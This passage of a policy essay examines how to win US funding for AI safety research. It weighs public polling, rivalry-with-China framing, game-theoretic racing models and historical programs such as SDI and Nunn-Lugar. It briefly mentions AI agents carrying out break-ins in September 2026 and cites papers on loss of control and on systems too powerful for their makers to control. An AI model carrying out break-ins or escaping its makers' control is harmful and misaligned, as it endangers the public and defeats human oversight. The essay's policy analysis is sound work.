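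Opponents of data centers are the best-organized critics of AI outside Washington. Political Wire reported in November 2026 that voters had sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. They object to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. A poll that Cappelletti cites found 53 percent of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. These voters might help slow the industry, but they have no particular reason to support safety research, and they might oppose a program that needed its own large computing facility.

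Broader polls look more encouraging for safety advocates. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll that year, 80 percent wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. But people who want strict rules may not want to pay for research, and they may care less about AI than about prices or health care when they vote. Still, Congress funded Apollo even though polls on the moon landing were much less favorable than these.

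Few universities or testing firms depend on public money for AI safety yet, so the coalition lacks the kind of supporter that protected medical research. Legislators therefore hear from people who fear AI and from companies that want to shape the rules, but much less often from people whose jobs depend on the appropriation.

### Which of Kingdon's streams was missing

In September 2026, the United States mainly lacked political support. The problem was on front pages, and proposals for a larger testing center had existed for at least a year. But the president was calling the danger a hoax, and the Speaker would not schedule a vote. In Britain in 2023, the prime minister wanted to lead on the subject, his party had a majority, and he could copy the design of the vaccine taskforce.

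The obstacle to funding depended on the amount. The increase to $27 million has been waiting for a yearly spending bill. Politics did not block it, since Trump's own administration had requested it and no member of the House Science Committee voted against the center. A program of $1 billion a year lacked both political support and a worked-out proposal. Nobody had itemized such a program, so even a sympathetic president would have had no plan to send to Congress.

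People who expect a shock to make funding possible could reasonably reply that this one was too small. The September break-ins killed nobody, and a president can dismiss a prediction more easily than a disaster with victims. Trump might have responded differently if agents had shut down hospitals. The American record isn't enough to settle this, because it combines a hostile president with a shock that caused no deaths.

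Timing may help advocates a little. If Congress extends current funding to February or March, the members elected in November will decide most of the 2027 budget, and the agents' break-ins will still be recent. But Trump will remain in office until January 2029 and can veto what they pass.

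## What a rivalry frame would do to an AI safety program

Officials have used competition with China to argue both for and against AI safety. In 2026 NIST cited foreign competitors when it asked for a bigger testing center, and President Trump cited China as a reason to do less about safety. A rivalry frame presents a problem as the danger that a named competitor will get ahead. This frame might bring a safety program more money. It could also change what the program does with that money, or speed up the AI development that worries the program's supporters.

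### Experiments that mention China

Many people in Washington assume the frame works. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while officials talked a great deal about China. But AI was also improving quickly in those years, so the talk may not have caused the increase.

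Experiments can separate the two by choosing at random who reads about China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results of the one closest to AI policy, which dates from 2018. Researchers told 2,000 American adults that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, then divided them into four groups. One group read nothing more, and another read an article quoting a National Security Council official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. The other two read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, in articles quoting Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking.

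The article about staying ahead hardly changed people's support for military AI or for cooperation with China. Musk's warning reduced support for military AI by 27 percent, while Hawking's had little effect. Missing answers probably do not explain these results, because GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* shows that 12 to 14 percent of people in every group gave no opinion. It has no table of the effects, so it is hard to tell how far people moved on the answer scale. Everyone had read about an arms race, so the experiment cannot show how people would have answered otherwise.

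An experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023 compared people who read a warning about China's military, spying and subsidies with people who read nothing about China. Those who read the warning were more willing to raise military spending, support companies in strategic industries, and restrict trade and scientific exchange with China. Both parties moved in the same direction, whether the warning came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. The only statistically significant difference between the parties was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Of these policies, support for strategic industries is the closest to a research budget. The greater support for restricting scientific exchange would be a concern for any program that depends on foreign researchers.

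Rivalry can also increase public support for non-military spending. In *Effect of geostrategic competition on public attitudes to aid*, a large sample of Australians became less hostile to foreign aid, and more supportive of aid to the Pacific, after reading about China's rise as a donor there.

Legislators may react differently from the public. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that American state legislators found stories about AI as persuasive as expert information. Their full study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, tested this with emails to more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails emphasized technological competition and others ethics, and legislators engaged with both about equally. Opening a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a budget, but nothing in the result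 suggests that legislators care only about competition.

None of these experiments asked about money for AI safety, so nobody knows whether mentioning China would raise support for it. Polls have asked about safety rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll in which guardrails also had more support than American leadership over China, although a campaign by artists who want AI companies to respect copyright paid for it.

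People who prefer safety can still care about leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI attach more importance to U.S. leadership. AAU, an association of research universities, found that 80 percent of Americans believed the statement that foreign rivals' research funding was a national crisis for the United States. The question did not mention the cost of a response, and AAU's members would receive much of the money spent on one.

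A rivalry frame would appeal more to Republicans than to Democrats. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the polling firm Engagious, conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Advocates who relied on this worry would speak mainly to Republican voters just as Democrats gain power in Congress.

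### Why racing could make developers less careful

Developers who fear losing a race can save time by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

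Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team's capability exceeds the next team's by d, and that the leader has chosen safety s. The follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below s − d. Its two options are then worth:

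- about s − d if it overtakes;
- s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win.

The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e. If d is at least e, it can choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 0.5. The follower has no reason to overtake, since overtaking and staying behind are each worth 0.3 to it. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8, although neither team's technology has changed.

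| Situation | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rivalry | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bitter rivalry | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bitter rivalry, lead doubled | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bitter rivalry, precautions cost half as much | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last row slightly extends the original model. If safety research halves the capability that a team gives up for each level of safety, the leader's safety becomes 2d/e, the same as if its lead had doubled. A safety program could therefore undo some of the harm from the rivalry frame that helped fund it. But if the frame raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, the capability given up for each level of safety would have to fall to 40% of its original amount to keep the risk unchanged.

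More information also raises the average risk in the model. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two bitter rivals who don't know either team's capability face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they know both, the chance averages about 67 percent, because the two teams are often close. This is awkward for a public testing center, because it publishes comparisons between American and Chinese models. Still, both teams would be safer knowing that one led by more than 0.5 than knowing nothing.

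Several of the model's assumptions are questionable. Every team gets the same payoff in a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A government that expected an accident in its rival's laboratory to hurt mainly the rival would behave differently. The model also caps enmity at 1, but some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than communist, which implies a value above 1. Finally, the teams in the model know the true danger. A leader who thinks AI catastrophe is a hoax might not give up any of a lead to take precautions.

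The model also treats enmity as fixed, and a speech to Congress about China might not change how engineers in California behave. They may already be competing as hard as they can, mostly with one another. If so, the rivalry frame would add little danger, and advocates could use it with fewer qualms.

A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models that competition with three companies moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company benefits from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited their research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent.

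When Gan also raises the share of computing that every company devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent without slowing the race, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. In this model, more safety research helps much less than slowing down. The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a published scenario, not an estimate, and the other results depend on it. The safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

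### Whether safety depends on staying ahead

In debates over AI policy, people who want the United States to lead emphasize d in the formula d/e, because a developer with a large lead has time for precautions, whereas their critics emphasize e.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should lead in AI because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". With that lead, he said, it could slow down at a critical moment to put more work into alignment, and it could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He also feared that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could stay in power indefinitely. On this view, a country that pauses for safety while its rival does not may gain no safety, since the rival will build the dangerous system instead.

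Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the plan would work. China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. The Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI but shown little concern about alignment, so it might not use its lead to work on safety. This last objection is the most damaging, because the case for leadership depends on what the leader does with its extra time.

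Two earlier papers criticize the idea of a race more directly. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, by discouraging careful debate about how to develop AI and persuading other countries that they had to compete. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a country would race only if it believed superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But its rival would then have a strong reason to attack first, and a system powerful enough to defeat a great power might be too powerful for its makers to control. They concluded that the two countries would be better off cooperating, if each could trust the other to do the same.

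This argument works best against people who expect AI to be a decisive weapon. Chessen and Martell instead expect AI to resemble a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and to benefit most the country that uses it most widely. In that case, a rival would have little reason to attack, but there would also be less reason to hurry. Chessen and Martell want their Apollo-style program to include diplomacy with China to avoid a dangerous escalation.

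Comparisons with nuclear weapons seem to make an AI race more likely. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, since the head of an AI company can release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. But she thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a race would not allow.

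*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates a US national AI project racing for global control as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low-risk for misuse by criminals. It also rates today's lightly regulated competition between companies as high-risk for loss of control, and Barnett and Scher do not think that avoiding a national project would be enough to make AI safe. The ratings are their own judgments, and both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt.

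### Paying to match a threat that is not there

A program that exists because of a rival depends on that rival looking strong. Its contractors, its managers and the politicians who promoted it all have a reason to exaggerate the rival's strength, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to correct them.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher figures. Eisenhower doubted these figures, partly because of secret spy flights that he could not discuss in public. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

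The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, admitted in 1967 that with better information the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

The Manhattan Project also continued after its original reason was gone. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds as a result. The government had another reason to continue because it was still fighting Japan, but officials never asked whether the project should go on without the threat that had started it.

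Americans may be misjudging China's position in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes American investors as betting on huge gains from frontier models, and China as making narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which a government that believed in such a race would be unlikely to do.

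China may still be competing. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and a government can change its priorities quickly. Rendall and colleagues accept that talk of a race could push China into one.

A good testing center might show how China's AI compares with America's, as the satellites did for missiles. The American center tests Chinese models, and in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's lagged behind American ones. But a center whose billion-dollar budget depended on fear of China would have a reason to stop publishing such results. Congress could reduce the temptation by having another body, such as the National Academies, check the center's estimates.

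### When protection turns into capability

If a program's purpose is to beat a rival, its managers will be tempted to favor work that adds to national power. In AI, safety research and capability research already overlap. For example, safety researchers helped develop a method that uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. The method made models better at following instructions and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

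The Strategic Defense Initiative began as a protective program in March 1983, when President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by building a shield against Soviet missiles. Its budget rose from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 to more than $3 billion by 1987, and it spent about $30 billion in its first decade. It was one of the most successful efforts in American history to fund protection against a rival.

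The goal changed as engineers learned how hard the task was. In 1987 the Defense Department chose a first phase that would stop only part of a Soviet attack. Its purpose was to make Soviet leaders doubt that a first strike would succeed, which meant protecting the American ability to retaliate more than protecting cities. That year, an American Physical Society panel concluded that the plan's laser and particle-beam weapons needed at least another decade of research. The government never built the shield Reagan had described.

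The rivalry was only part of the reason for this change. A complete shield may have been impossible against any enemy, and managers had to find something achievable to do with the money. A safety program would be in the same position if alignment turned out to be very hard. Its managers might then move toward work that produces quick results and pleases the Defense Department, such as finding flaws in Chinese models or making military systems more reliable. Some of that work would be useful, but it would not solve alignment.

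Congress could write safety protections into the law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven for a government project to build AI as capable as humans, and several would suit a smaller safety program. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk at each stage. The project would also have to keep open the option of abandoning its goal. This would be hard for a program Congress had created to win a race, because its leaders would have to tell Congress that the country should stop.

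### Secrecy and lost cooperation

A government that fears a rival will want to keep its discoveries secret. It has good reason to guard model weights and instructions for making weapons. But if a safety technique works, the rest of the world is safer when the rival uses it too.

Secrecy can also shut out allies. Britain had helped the United States start the atomic bomb project, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain. Many members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements to cooperate. Britain then built a bomb by itself and tested it in 1952. Similar secrecy in an AI safety program could damage current work with Britain, Canada and Australia.

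But Congress changed the law in 1958, after Sputnik, to allow close nuclear cooperation with Britain again. Fear of a common rival can bring allies together, so the damage depends partly on whom the law allows to take part.

The effect on people of Chinese descent may be harder to limit. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* reports a survey and an experiment in which stories about a Chinese threat increased resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. Many AI researchers in American laboratories come from China, and a safety program would need to hire some of them. It could lose good applicants by treating them as suspects.

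Cooperation with China is uncertain. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The talks were due to begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But within a week of the agreement, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments can evidently discuss accidents while treating each other as competitors, but joint research is harder.

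The Strategic Defense Initiative had a similar effect on arms control. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to eliminate most or all of their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the program to the laboratory and Reagan refused. But the two leaders signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles 14 months later, and some of Reagan's supporters argue that fear of the program made the Soviets more willing to negotiate.

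### What happens when the rival fades

Apollo's budget fell once the United States was clearly winning the race to the moon. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, was canceled before it was finished.

European physicists made two major discoveries in 1983, and American physicists wanted a much larger machine to regain the lead. Reagan approved it in 1987. It would be a ring 54 miles around, built under the prairie south of Dallas for about $4.4 billion. Supporters presented it as a test of American leadership in science, which the Cold War still made seem important to national security.

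By 1993 the estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider had passed $10 billion, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and a new president wanted to reduce the deficit. The House voted by about two to one to cancel the project. The government had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

The end of the Cold War was only one cause. The rising cost and complaints about management would have caused trouble anyway, and legislators from other states lost interest after the government chose a site in Texas. Presenting the machine as an American victory also made it harder to raise money abroad. The government wanted other countries, above all Japan, to contribute more than a billion dollars, but they had little reason to pay for a project meant to put the United States ahead of everyone else.

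In June 1993, the space station survived a House vote by 216 to 215, a day before the House first voted that year to cancel the collider. Later that year, the Clinton administration brought Russia into the station program. Supporters could now describe the station as a way to work with a former enemy and keep its rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. In 1994, the station survived another attempt to cancel it by 278 to 155. NASA had also redesigned the station to cost less, so Russia's participation does not explain the whole difference.

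China is unlikely to disappear as the Soviet Union did. An AI safety program is more likely to lose support because Americans decide they are safely ahead, or because a president makes a deal with China. Supporters could prepare by giving the program a second purpose from the start, just as biodefense also served ordinary medical research.

### Other ways to justify the money

One alternative is to present uncontrolled AI as a threat to every country. The argument still depends on fear, but no country gains from another's loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when governments would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, and the answer depends a lot on how bad they think a loss of control would be. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, a government that sees disaster as far worse than a rival's success has low enmity. Safety research could help by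 giving governments better evidence about the danger.

The public may be receptive in both China and the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, October 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

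But warning about human extinction is a poor way to win people over. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Supporters won over by concern for jobs or children would probably want the money spent on retraining or protecting children online.

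Another approach keeps the competition but makes reliability the goal. Chessen and Martell argue that people adopt technology only when they trust it, so the country with the most reliable AI will gain the most. This frame would suit a Congress that dislikes regulation, and companies could support it without admitting that their products might cause a catastrophe. Its weakness is that customers mostly notice everyday errors. A model could be reliable enough to sell widely and still behave dangerously in rare situations that no customer has tested.

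The United States has also funded safety work with a rival. As the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, American officials worried that its nuclear weapons might be stolen or sold. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed taking $1 billion from the defense budget for aid to the Soviets, but dropped the idea when it became clear that voters opposed helping an old enemy. Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, then proposed spending up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. They presented it as protection for Americans, and the Senate approved it by 86 to 8.

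This is perhaps the best evidence that framing can matter, since the two proposals came only weeks apart. The comparison is imperfect because the second proposal was smaller, paid for different things, and drew on existing defense funds, so Congress did not have to find more money.

The Nunn-Lugar program helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan give up all their nuclear warheads by 1996, and it paid to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads in total. It usually received about $400 million a year. Including related programs in other departments, the United States was spending about $1 billion a year on this work by the early 2000s, which is what a large AI safety program would cost.

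The United States was paying a former rival that was short of money and, at first, welcomed the help. China is neither poor nor collapsing, and it would have to contribute as an equal and accept inspections. Russia's cooperation did not last either. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the main agreement, and most of the remaining work there ended in 2014, after its first invasion of Ukraine.
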